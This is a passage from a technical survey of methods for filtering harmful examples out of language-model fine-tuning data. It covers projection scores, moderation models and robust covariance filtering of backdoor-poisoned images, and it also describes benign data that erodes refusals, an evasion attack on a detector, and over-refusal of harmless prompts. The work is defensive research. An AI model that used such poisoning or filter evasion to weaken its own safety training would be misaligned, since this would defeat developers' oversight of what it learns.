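They then measured the damage from the harmful examples that filtering missed. They mixed different numbers of harmful pairs into the data for their five narrow tasks, and in one condition used only the 392 pairs that GPT-4o had missed. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that received a harmful answer, averaged over the five tasks.

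| Model | No harmful pairs | 100 random | 392 missed by GPT-4o | 500 random | All 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 4.1 | 35.5 | 36.2 | 59.9 | 62.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 11.9 | 34.8 | 55.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15.2 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 3.7 | 39.9 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 52.6 |

For Gemma and Qwen, the 392 harmful pairs that the judge missed did about as much damage as 100 random harmful pairs, probably because the missed pairs were milder or mislabelled. A judge therefore protects the model somewhat better than you would expect from its recall. If the projection score also misses mainly mild examples, that would help explain why the 370 harmful examples left in SAFT's filtered data did so little damage.

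A few hundred harmful examples are enough to do most of the damage, so a filter that removes half of the harmful data can leave a model almost as harmful as before. In Mistral, catching 74% of the harmful pairs lowered the harmful rate only from 55.0% to 48.7%. The tasks have between about 5,000 and 78,000 training examples, so the 392 missed pairs make up only 0.5% of the data for the largest one.

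Recent moderation models can be compared with SAFT on the same task by converting their error rates into counts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a 0.8-billion-parameter moderation model that misses 19.4% of unsafe BeaverTails answers and flags 18.3% of safe ones. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 81.4% for a small classifier trained on labelled activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table applies these rates to a dataset like SAFT's, with 900 harmful and 2,100 benign examples. The classifier's row assumes that its test data was 57% unsafe, like the standard BeaverTails test set.

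| Filter | Harmful removed | Benign removed | Precision | Harmful share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 295 | 687 | 30% | 30% |
| Projection score | 530 | 452 | 54% | 18% |
| Classifier on activations | 733 | 435 | 63% | 9% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 725 | 384 | 65% | 9% |

Both supervised methods leave fewer than half as many harmful examples in the data as the projection score does, and they remove fewer benign ones. HaloGuard is also much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models that SAFT uses for scoring. On BeaverTails, a developer with access to a current moderation model therefore has little reason to prefer the projection score. It may have an advantage on kinds of harm that moderation models do not cover, but the SAFT experiments do not test those.

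Most papers report only F1, which is harder to interpret:

| Method | F1 on BeaverTails | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverDam, trained on BeaverTails | 89.9 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | 86.5 | *RealGuard* (2026) |
| GPT-4 | 86.1 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | *Safety Beyond the Interface* |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 20 billion parameters | 83.8 | Lenin and colleagues |
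| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | *FanarGuard* (2025) |

F1 is misleading for judging a filter here. On a test set that is 57% unsafe, flagging every pair gives an F1 of 73, which makes Llama Guard 3 appear worse than flagging everything. Llama Guard 2 has an F1 of about 72 on BeaverTails and a recall near 57%, which implies a precision of roughly 90% or more. It misses many harmful pairs but removes few benign ones. If SAFT removed the same shares of each class on this test set, its F1 would be about 67. BeaverDam leads partly because it was trained on BeaverTails labels. A developer should not use it both to filter the data and to measure the resulting model's harmfulness, because the measurement would miss any error BeaverDam made while filtering.

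Moderation models, like SAFT, can fail to take the answer into account. Lenin and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. After ordinary training, the model got only 13.9% of these pairs right because it had learned to judge the prompt. In its training data, 98% of unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so it rarely needed the rest of the response to classify them. A second round of training on 106,043 responses designed to correct the error raised its average F1 over six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6. A developer can use BeaverTails to run the same check on any judge before using it as a filter.

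False alarms are much rarer on ordinary data than on BeaverTails. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe pairs among about 41,700 other examples, mostly ordinary chat, so π was about 0.2%. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 200 examples, or under 0.5% of the data, few enough for people to check by hand. Pan and colleagues then used the confirmed cases to search for others with similar gradients. This detected unsafe examples better than the moderation models alone, and retraining on the filtered data produced safer models. Such a low π would be the hardest setting for the projection score.

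Other researchers already use moderation models as filters. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a moderation model to several defences against harmful fine-tuning. The model is a version of Llama Guard 3 trained further on BeaverTails and Alpaca.

However, a filter that agrees with harm labels does not necessarily produce a safer model. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed the 30 most suspicious training examples and retrained. In one of its settings, choosing them by their estimated influence on unsafe answers improved safety more than choosing them with WildGuard. *Follow the Gradient* found a similar gap on Tulu 3, where little of the content is openly harmful. It used Qwen 3 8B to score every example for safety and removed the worst 20%. Attack success in the three small models stayed within two points of the unfiltered level, at 47.3%, 39.0% and 46.3%. Removing the same number of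 examples by gradient similarity to unsafe answers lowered attack success to 37.0%, 30.3% and 41.3%.

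## When the top directions track style or topic, and ways to correct it

A projection score is high for any example far from the mean along the top directions, whether or not the example is harmful. In a fine-tuning set, examples often differ most in topic, length, language, format or source. If the top direction, v_1, tracks one of these, the filter removes the benign examples that are most unusual in that respect and keeps most of the harmful ones.

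Suppose that 5% of 3,000 examples are in Swahili and the rest are in English, and that 10% of the examples in each language are harmful. The Swahili average lies 6 within-group standard deviations from the English one, and the harmful average lies 3 from the benign one in a perpendicular direction. Language then adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.7 to the variance along its direction, while harm adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.8 along its own, so v_1 follows language. Swahili examples score about 33 on average and English ones about 1. A filter that removes the top 10% deletes all 150 Swahili examples and the 150 highest-scoring English ones. About 30 of these 300 are harmful, the same as with random removal. A developer who tests the fine-tuned model only in English will not notice the loss of the Swahili examples.

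With equal numbers of examples in each language, v_1 tracks language even more closely, but both language averages are now 3 units from the overall mean, so the filter no longer flags one language more than the other. It doesn't identify harmful examples either, because the ranking depends on chance variation within each language.

### Paraphrased prompts and higher scores

Fang and colleagues suspected that phrasing, instruction style, length and templates affect the top directions, and they tested the effect of phrasing. They took benign prompts from VLGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts with images, and paraphrased the text by back-translation (machine-translating it into another language and back). This changed the words and sentence structure but kept the meaning. The paraphrases received systematically higher projection scores than the originals, and their scores overlapped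 much more with those of the malicious prompts.

The paper shows this in a plot without giving AUROCs, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. The test also did not paraphrase the malicious prompts. If back-translation raises their scores too, the effect might be smaller in an entirely translated dataset. The risk is greatest for mixed datasets, such as those that combine native English text with machine-translated instructions or text by second-language writers.

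### When harmful and benign examples come from different datasets

Researchers often build a test mixture by adding harmful examples from one dataset to benign examples from another. The two datasets usually differ in style, length and format too, so a score can separate them without detecting harm.

One of VLMGuard's three mixtures takes all its malicious prompts from JailBreakV-28K, a jailbreak collection, and all its benign ones from a set of image captions. On this mixture, perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model rather than how harmful it is, reached an AUROC of 0.81 with one model and 0.85 with another. It reached only 0.51 to 0.54 on the other two mixtures, where the VLGuard dataset supplies both malicious and benign prompts. Wording alone therefore separates many of the malicious prompts from the benign ones in the first mixture. VLMGuard also did best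 on that mixture with every model tested, reaching 0.98 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Fang and colleagues ran a control on VLGuard alone, so that benign and malicious prompts came from the same source. VLMGuard's AUROC was 0.911, compared with 0.944 and 0.920 on the mixtures that add malicious prompts from a second source. Source differences therefore explain little of those two results. The control doesn't show whether this also holds for the jailbreak mixture, where no benign prompts come from the same source as the malicious ones.

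A single source can also contain a confound. In the paper's examples from VLGuard, requests for medical or financial advice scored far higher than requests to describe the same image. A detector could classify these examples correctly just by recognising requests for advice.

SAFT's main experiments avoid the source confound, because the same annotation project produced both the safe and the unsafe pairs in BeaverTails. This may be one reason SAFT's AUROC of 0.69 is so much lower than VLMGuard's figures.

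### Checking what v_1 measures

The quickest check is to sort the examples by their signed coordinate ⟨z_i, v_1⟩ and read about 20 from each end and 20 from the middle. Sorting by score would mix the two ends. If one end is Python code and the other is small talk, v_1 reflects the task. If k is above 1, the other directions need the same check.

The developer can also check whether the scores correlate with recorded attributes such as length, source, language or format. The signed coordinate is better for this than the score. If the coordinate rises steadily with length, the shortest and longest examples both get high scores, so the correlation between score and length can be close to zero even though length determines the score. For source and language, the developer can simply compare the share of examples that the filter would remove from each group. If it would remove 60% of one source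 and 2% of the others, that source may be bad, or it may only have an odd prompt format.

If labelled examples are available, AUROC should be calculated within each source as well as for the whole sample. Suppose source A has 100 harmful and 100 benign examples, and source B has 800 benign ones. Every example in A scores higher than every example in B, but within A the scores are unrelated to harmfulness. A harmful example then scores higher than all 800 benign examples in B and, on average, half of the 100 in A. The overall AUROC is therefore 850/900, or 0.94, even though the AUROC within A is 0.5.

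The last check is to rerun the filter within one topic or source, with a new mean and new singular vectors. If the examples that ranked highest in the full dataset are no longer near the top, differences between groups probably produced their scores. Scoring each group separately can also be a permanent fix, as Tran and colleagues did with image labels. However, the filter will miss a group in which nearly every example is harmful, because harmful examples are typical of that group. Removing a fixed share of every group also deletes benign examples from groups that contain no harmful ones.

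### Rescaling by the benign covariance

Hayase and colleagues designed their method, SPECTRE, for cases where the difference between clean and poisoned examples lies along a direction with little variance. It estimates how widely the clean data varies in each direction and divides that variation out before looking for a top direction. For one image label, the steps are:

1. Centre the embeddings and project them onto the first k singular vectors, which leaves k coordinates per image.
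2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂ of the clean images with a robust method, meaning one whose estimates a small share of corrupted points can shift only slightly.
3. Rescale every image: z̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(z − μ̂). Clean images now have a variance of about 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
4. Score the images, with more weight on directions where the whole dataset still has a variance above 1.
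5. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the number of poisoned images.

After step 3, large variation among the clean images no longer turns the top direction away from the poisoned ones. In the stretched ten-point example, benign variation had turned v_1 away from the harmful points. Rescaling by the benign mean and covariance makes v_1 point toward them again, so they score 50 along it, while no benign point scores more than 2.

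The covariance estimate has to be robust because the poisoned examples also add to the ordinary covariance. Whitening with the ordinary covariance makes the variance 1 in every direction, so there is no top direction. The squared distance from the mean can still rank the harmful examples highest, but by a much smaller margin. In the stretched example, the harmful points score 3.8 and the highest benign points score 2.7.

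The score in step 4 is a weighted average of the squared coordinates after whitening. A direction's weight is exp(4e/e_max), where e is its variance minus 1 and e_max is the largest e of any direction. The direction with the largest e therefore gets about 55 times the weight of a direction whose e is zero. Hayase and colleagues also tried the two extremes, using only the top direction or weighting all directions equally. With 500 poisoned images and one mark, the top direction alone missed 118 of them, equal weights missed three, and the exponential weights missed none. With 62 poisoned images and three marks, equal weights missed 22 and the other two methods missed five each.

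They also tested the rescaling by itself. The table shows how many poisoned images each version removed when trucks carried a coloured pixel and a false "deer" label. All three versions use the weighted score from step 4, so the numbers without rescaling differ from those given earlier for the plain filter.

| Marks | Poisoned images added | Removed, no rescaling | Removed, ordinary covariance | Removed, robust covariance |
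|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| 1 | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| 1 | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| 3 | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| 3 | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |

Ordinary rescaling helps in most rows, and robust rescaling finds nearly all the poisoned images. After retraining, the classifiers labelled at most 0.2% of marked test trucks as deer. SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in nine runs of the attack that used real deer, even when there were only 62 poisoned images.

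The number of directions, k, still matters. Guarantees for the robust estimate need on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the poisoned share. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is more than a billion examples, and each label had 5,000. Even 50 directions would require 250,000, so SPECTRE runs on far fewer examples than its guarantees require. With k fixed at 20, it removed 77% of the poisoned images on average but none in the worst case. With k at 100, it removed 87% on average and 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues therefore run the filter for every k, whiten all the data with the covariance of the images that remain, and keep the k that gives the highest average score. This method needs no labels and removed 98% on average and 87% in the worst case.

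All of these results come from CIFAR-10 classifiers already trained on the poisoned images. The method is less reliable on other image data. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that it worked on some datasets but detected poisoned images with at most 50% accuracy on another.

SPECTRE has further problems with fine-tuning data. It needs an estimate of how many examples are harmful, and its guarantees assume that clean data follows a single bell-shaped distribution, which is less plausible for a mixture of recipes, code and homework help than for pictures of deer. Its robust estimate also treats the majority of the data as clean, so it can correct for a difference that runs through most of the data, such as length, but not for a small benign group. In the Swahili example, the estimator could treat the 150 Swahili examples as contamination, and whitening would then leave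 them as conspicuous as before. A developer who knows the groups should subtract each group's average first. A trusted benign sample that includes the rare groups would also solve this, because its covariance can be estimated without a robust method.

### Training a classifier on the scores

HaloScope and VLMGuard use the projection score only to produce pseudo-labels for a small classifier:

1. Score every unlabelled example with the singular-value weights.
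2. Label the examples above a threshold "malicious" (or "false", in HaloScope) and the rest "benign" (or "true").
3. Train a small neural network to predict these labels from the full embeddings.
4. Use the network's output as the new score.

HaloScope's network has two layers, with 1,024 hidden units, and trains for 50 epochs. VLMGuard's has three layers and trains for 20. Training does not change the language model. In VLMGuard's formula, the training loss is the average loss over the flagged prompts plus the average loss over the rest, so both groups count equally however few prompts are flagged.

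Du and colleagues tested HaloScope on four question-answering datasets, where it had to detect false answers. These are its AUROCs and those of the best competing method in each case:

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B, best other method | Llama-2-7B, HaloScope | OPT-6.7B, best other method | OPT-6.7B, HaloScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.680 | 0.786 | 0.639 | 0.732 |
| TriviaQA | 0.760 | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.724 |
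| CoQA | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.712 | 0.776 |
| TydiQA-GP | 0.804 | 0.940 | 0.753 | 0.810 |

HaloScope's lead is large on some datasets but within the noise on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2, a classifier trained on the true labels scored 0.810, only slightly higher than HaloScope's 0.786.

VLMGuard's main results use π = 0.005. The table compares VLMGuard with judges, which are models asked for the probability that a prompt will lead to a harmful answer, and with GuardRank, a detector trained on fully labelled data.

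| Method | JailBreakV and captions | VLGuard and MLLMGuard | VLGuard and MSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMGuard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.981 | 0.944 | 0.920 |
| VLMGuard, LLaVA-7B | 0.966 | 0.919 | 0.905 |
| GuardRank, LLaVA-7B | 0.980 | 0.922 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 0.942 | 0.864 | 0.876 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B as judge | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.830 |

VLMGuard's win over GPT-5.4 with a 7-billion-parameter model is impressive, but the test conditions favoured VLMGuard. The judges received a generic question, while VLMGuard used 100 labelled examples from the same benchmarks to choose its settings. The benchmarks also count some requests for restricted advice as malicious, and a judge can't apply this rule unless the prompt includes it. Newer judges may also do better.

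With a text-only model, the more relevant setup for a developer who wants to filter text, VLMGuard's AUROC on the VLGuard and MSSBench mixture was 0.797 instead of 0.920. Part of the drop is unavoidable because some of these requests are unsafe only in combination with the image. The same text-only model reached 0.628 as a judge.

On the VLGuard and MLLMGuard mixture, a threshold that flagged 1% of benign test prompts caught 74.5% of malicious ones. At that threshold, precision would be 89% if 10% of prompts were malicious (π = 0.1), but only 27% if 0.5% were (π = 0.005).

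The classifier did better than the projection score alone on all four of HaloScope's datasets and all three of VLMGuard's mixtures, though both papers show this only in charts. Du and colleagues give figures for classifiers trained on pseudo-labels from three other scores used to detect false answers. In all six comparisons, the classifier had a higher AUROC than the score used directly, by 0.012 to 0.044. One score that started at 0.488, slightly worse than chance, rose only to 0.525.

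To clean a fine-tuning set this way, the developer should train the classifier on one half of the data and use it to score the other half, then swap. Otherwise the classifier may memorise the pseudo-labels it is supposed to correct. People who know how a detector works can try to evade it, and the strongest attack that Fang and colleagues tried lowered VLMGuard's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.824.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

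On the VLGuard and MSSBench mixture at π = 0.005, the projection score flagged 20 prompts as malicious, but only five were. The classifier trained on them still reached 0.920, even though 15 of its 20 "malicious" examples were mislabeled.

If the errors are random within each class, this is not surprising. Let R be the share of malicious prompts that the score flags and F the share of benign ones. If these shares are the same for every kind of prompt within a class, then for a prompt with embedding z

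P(flagged | z) = F + (R − F) · P(malicious | z)

With R = 5/6 = 0.83 and F = 15/1,275 = 0.012, the right-hand side is 0.012 + 0.82 · P(malicious | z), which rises with the probability of malice. A classifier that predicts the flags perfectly would therefore rank prompts exactly as one trained on the true labels would. Low precision doesn't change this ranking as long as R is greater than F, but it does mean the classifier needs more data.

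The errors are not random, though, because the score is calculated from the embedding, which therefore determines every flag. A large enough network, trained for long enough, would learn to reproduce the projection score, mistakes included. The classifier can improve on the score only because it is too simple or trained too briefly to do this.

A very simple classifier shows what it might learn instead. Suppose it ranks prompts along the line from the average unflagged prompt to the average flagged one. Let p be the precision of the flags, δ the difference between the malicious and benign averages, and η the difference between the average flagged benign prompt and the average benign prompt. The classifier's direction is then roughly

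pδ + (1 − p)η

If the wrongly flagged prompts vary, with some at each end of v_1, their differences cancel and η is small. The malicious prompts share a direction, so δ influences the classifier more than η does, even at low precision. The classifier can then also distinguish the two ends of v_1, which the squared score cannot. But if the wrongly flagged prompts have something in common, such as being in Swahili, η is large and the classifier learns to detect Swahili. At a precision of 25%, η has as much influence as δ when it is only a third as long. The developer should therefore read the flagged examples before training on them, to check that any mistakes are scattered rather than a whole benign group.

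VLMGuard's AUROC was still 0.882 with a single malicious prompt in the training mixture, which suggests that averaging out the errors is not the whole explanation. Unless the threshold flagged only a handful of prompts, nearly all of the "malicious" training examples were benign, and the classifier's direction was almost entirely η. The classifier could then work only if the flagged benign prompts differed from the unflagged prompts in roughly the way that malicious prompts do. The 100 labelled examples may have helped, because Fang and colleagues used them to pick the layer and number of directions with the best AUROC. In a dataset that varies mainly in topic or language, there may be no combination that works.

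Detection improves when malicious examples make up a larger share of the data, as expected from the variance argument. With the same six malicious prompts, cutting the benign prompts from 1,275 to 100 raised AUROC from 0.920 to 0.978. Developers can increase that share by not scoring data from sources they trust completely.

### Unusual benign prompts

Fang and colleagues also tested whether VLMGuard mistakes unusual benign prompts for malicious ones. They added 200 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of expert-level questions with images, to the training mixture and another 200 to the test set. The MMMU questions differed more from the ordinary benign prompts (0.97 on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) than the malicious prompts did (0.74). The classifier still gave most of the MMMU questions low scores, well separated from those of the malicious prompts.

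This result is better than the theory suggests. The MMMU questions made up 13.5% of the training mixture and the malicious prompts 0.4%. If both groups were equally far from the ordinary prompts, the MMMU group would add about 29 times as much variance, so it should have dominated v_1 and made up most of the flagged set. The paper doesn't give the pseudo-labels for this run, so it's unclear whether the projection score didn't flag the MMMU questions, perhaps because they differ too much from one another to share a direction, or did flag them and the classifier corrected the error. Only the second explanation would show that the classifier can handle a large benign group with high scores.

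### The result at π = 0.9

VLMGuard's AUROC changes little as π rises, although the mean-shift term in its score-gap bound turns negative above 0.5:

| π | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.967 |
| 0.3 | 0.941 |
| 0.5 | 0.949 |
| 0.7 | 0.965 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 |

At π = 0.9, the term's factor of 1 − 2π is −0.8, and the classifier cannot correct this on its own. If the score flags benign prompts more often than malicious ones, R is smaller than F, and a classifier trained on the flags would rank the prompts backwards, with an AUROC well below 0.5.

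Fang and colleagues write that they kept the benign prompts unchanged and varied the number of malicious ones, but the training set has too few malicious prompts for some of their runs. With 1,275 benign prompts, π = 0.7 would take 2,975 malicious prompts and π = 0.9 would take 11,475, but the set has only 1,326. They must have dropped benign prompts, repeated malicious ones or defined π differently in these runs. The run at π = 0.5 is possible as described, though, and the mean-shift term is zero there, so the result still needs another explanation.

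One possible explanation is that the malicious prompts vary more than the benign ones along the top directions, which would raise their average score relative to the benign prompts. This may well be true in this mixture, because the malicious prompts come from two datasets and the benign ones from only one. At π = 0.9, the extra variance would have to exceed 0.8 α_kΔ², where α_k is the share of δ that the top directions capture. Using the labelled examples to choose the layer and k may also have favoured settings where this holds. If the code also used those examples to decide whether high or low scores count as malicious, that would fully explain the result, but the paper describes no such step.

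The projection scores at π = 0.5 and above, taken before any classifier is trained, would show which explanation is right. Until someone publishes them, a developer whose dataset may be more than about a third harmful should check on labelled examples whether harmful ones score higher than benign ones. If they tend to score lower, the filter will tend to remove benign examples and keep harmful ones.

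## Examples that are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless

Checking a filter against labelled examples works only if people can tell which label is right. The mixture model treats every example as entirely harmful or entirely harmless, but fine-tuning data contains four kinds of example that fit neither class well. The projection score can be wrong for a different reason on each kind.

| Kind of example | Illustration | What the score tends to do |
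|---|---|---|
| Harmless text that reads as harmful | "How do I kill a Python process?" | Rises if v_1 reflects alarming vocabulary |
| Harmful question with a safe answer | A request for help with shoplifting, followed by a refusal | Stays almost the same whatever the answer is |
| Harmless text that weakens refusals | A bulleted list of tips for moving house | Stays low, so the example remains in the dataset |
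| Dual-use or disputed text | A question about how a piece of malware spreads | Follows the topic, with no agreed label to check it against |

### Harmless text that reads as harmful

Over-refusal test sets measure how often chat models refuse harmless requests because of a word such as "kill", but the same prompts can test a filter. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench is larger, and its toxic subset has 600 prompts that a model should still refuse, according to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025).

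Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on last-layer embeddings to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but they flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers also had GPT-4o make malicious prompts harmless without changing their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers flagged 63–92% of these harmless versions. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the classifiers flagged at most 17% of them. The classifiers had therefore learned, in large part, how people phrase malicious requests.

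Schwarz (*The Entanglement Wall*, 2026) got almost the opposite result on the same 250 prompts. For each of five models, Schwarz took the direction from the average of 100 ordinary prompts to the average of 100 harmful ones, and set a threshold that caught about 95% of harmful prompts. This threshold flagged between 0% and 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. The position of the threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. A trained classifier tends to place its boundary midway between ordinary and harmful prompts, whereas Schwarz's threshold was at the near edge of the harmful group. If XSTest's safe prompts lie between the two groups, the classifier would flag many and Schwarz's threshold would flag few. The two studies also used different layers and tokens.

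*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses a score much closer to the projection score than these two detectors, which learned from labels. It takes the top principal component of 200 safe prompts and measures how unusually large or small a new prompt's angle to that component is. In six small Qwen models, this score separated harmful prompts from XSTest's safe ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.

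That result is limited because the harmful prompts all came from one dataset, AdvBench, and their angles varied only about a tenth as much as those of ordinary prompts. AdvBench and XSTest also differ so much in wording that Schwarz could separate them with an AUROC of 0.976 using word frequencies alone. A filter that passes this test may still fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words.

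The choice of token is another source of false alarms. SAFT takes its embedding at the start of the response, where it may mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 chat models with a monitor that compares each prompt with the averages of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. When the monitor used embeddings from the last token before the reply, harmless prompts that the model refused scored higher than harmless prompts that it answered in 89% of comparisons for the median model. The figure was 62% with embeddings from the last token of the user's instruction.

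The models refused between 23 and 123 of the 638 harmless prompts in this test. If v_1 follows the same refusal signal, a filter will delete the harmless requests that its scoring model wrongly refuses. Reading the embedding at the end of the instruction reduces this problem but lowers accuracy. On reworded prompts, the monitor's median AUROC for harm was 0.62 at that position, compared with 0.78 just before the reply.

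### One question, two answers

Suppose a dataset contains two copies of the BeaverTails question about stealing from a grocery store, one answered with a refusal and the other with instructions. A developer would want to keep the refusal and remove the instructions.

SAFT takes its embedding too early to reflect the answer, so both records get almost the same score. If both score 10, every threshold gets one of them wrong. With τ = 8 the filter deletes both, including the refusal, and with τ = 12 it keeps both, including the instructions.

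This limits the AUROC. Let h be the share of harmful examples, and b the share of benign ones, that come from questions stored once with each kind of answer. Among these, the two classes have identical scores, so a harmful example outscores a benign one only half the time. Even if the filter ranked every other pair of examples correctly, its AUROC could be at most

1 − hb/2

With h = b = 0.5 the limit is 0.875, and when every question has both answers it is 0.5.

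A dataset with only one answer per question has a similar limit, because the score can reflect only how likely a question is to get a harmful answer. Suppose half the questions get a harmful answer 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A score that identified the riskier half perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.80. Questions in BeaverTails often have both harmful and harmless answers, which helps explain SAFT's AUROC of 0.69.

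Losing the refusals matters more than losing the same number of recipes, because the refusals teach the model how to respond to a harmful request. This fits the earlier result of Hu and colleagues, who got most of their protection from adding safe answers.

### Refusals on the far side of the mean

An embedding taken at the end of the response can reflect the whole answer. But because the score is squared, a refusal and a harmful answer may get the same score even if they differ from ordinary text in opposite ways.

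Suppose 100 examples have these coordinates along v_1:

| Examples | Number | Coordinate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Refusals | 10 | −4 | 16 |

The mean is 0, so centring changes nothing. Any threshold between 0 and 16 deletes all ten harmful answers and all ten refusals. The AUROC is still 0.94, because the harmful answers outscore 80 of the 90 benign examples and tie with the other ten, which are the refusals. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would not notice that the filter had deleted every refusal.

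Using the signed coordinate fixes this, but the developer has to find out which side is harmful, because it varies between models. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, the average harmful prompt was at a wider angle to the top component than safe prompts were in Qwen3.5-0.8B (1.80 radians compared with 1.17), but at a narrower angle in Qwen2.5-0.5B (1.34 compared with 1.82). A handful of labelled refusals and harmful answers is enough to identify the harmful side for one model and layer.

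Counting the refusals among the deleted examples is also worthwhile. A language-model judge is better suited to this than a search for stock phrases such as "I can't help", which will miss many refusals. Mishra and colleagues had an outside auditor check 135 replies to harmful prompts that a phrase search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers or refusals worded differently.

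### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Some examples contain nothing objectionable, but training on them makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported this effect. According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), it was the first paper to show that fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, makes a chat model refuse less often. The same effect appears in models that take audio.

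*What Is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looked for ordinary examples that make a model less safe when it is fine-tuned on them. It ranked ordinary examples by how similar their embeddings or gradients were to those of 100 harmful examples. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most damaging examples tended to be lists, bullet points and mathematics.

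Similarity to harmful text may not be the real cause. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by embedding and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-format questions. It did the same with Dolly, another general instruction dataset, and compared both results with those from the 100 examples that the 2024 method selects.

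| Training data | Harmfulness with Alpaca | Harmfulness with Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 examples most similar to harmful ones | 40.7% | 52.3% |
| 100 examples from one cluster | 56.3% | 68.7% |

The original model scored 0%, and training it on 100 openly harmful examples raised its score to 75%. According to the paper, the model overfits to a narrow set of near-identical examples and loses its earlier training. If so, a small, uniform dataset would be risky whatever its subject.

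Larger samples also make models less safe. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples at a time. They chose the examples either at random or with a filter, described in the next section, that is designed to find safety-degrading data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench test set that succeeded.

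| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alpaca, random | Alpaca, riskiest | Dolly, random | Dolly, riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 39.3 | 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 18.5 | 39.0 | 51.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.0 | 11.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 86.5 |

For all three models, random examples from Dolly did more damage than the riskiest ones from Alpaca. Choosing a different dataset can therefore matter more than filtering the one at hand.

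The damage may also come late in training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. At first, the model's weights moved quickly in the direction that harmful training data would have moved them, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, yet the score dropped below 1. This would fit the earlier finding that a model trained for fewer steps stays safer, as Llama-2 did after random removal.

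It is not obvious how the projection score could identify these examples. Their content is ordinary, so they usually lie near the mean and the filter keeps them. A large cluster of lists could pull v_1 towards itself and get high scores, but only because of its format. In the comparison with benign-only training, SAFT may have removed some damaging benign examples, but topic could also explain the result.

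One group of examples is both harmless and alarming. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned models on harmless requests that the models tended to refuse, each paired with an ordinary, helpful answer. Llama Guard flagged none of this data. A judge rated the fine-tuned models' answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help):

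| Model | Ordinary Alpaca data | Harmless requests the model tended to refuse | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

The models had learned to answer requests they would otherwise have refused, and they carried this over to harmful requests. The effect depended strongly on the number of these examples. In a training set of 1,000, the average rating was 1.33 when a tenth were of this type and 2.47 when all were.

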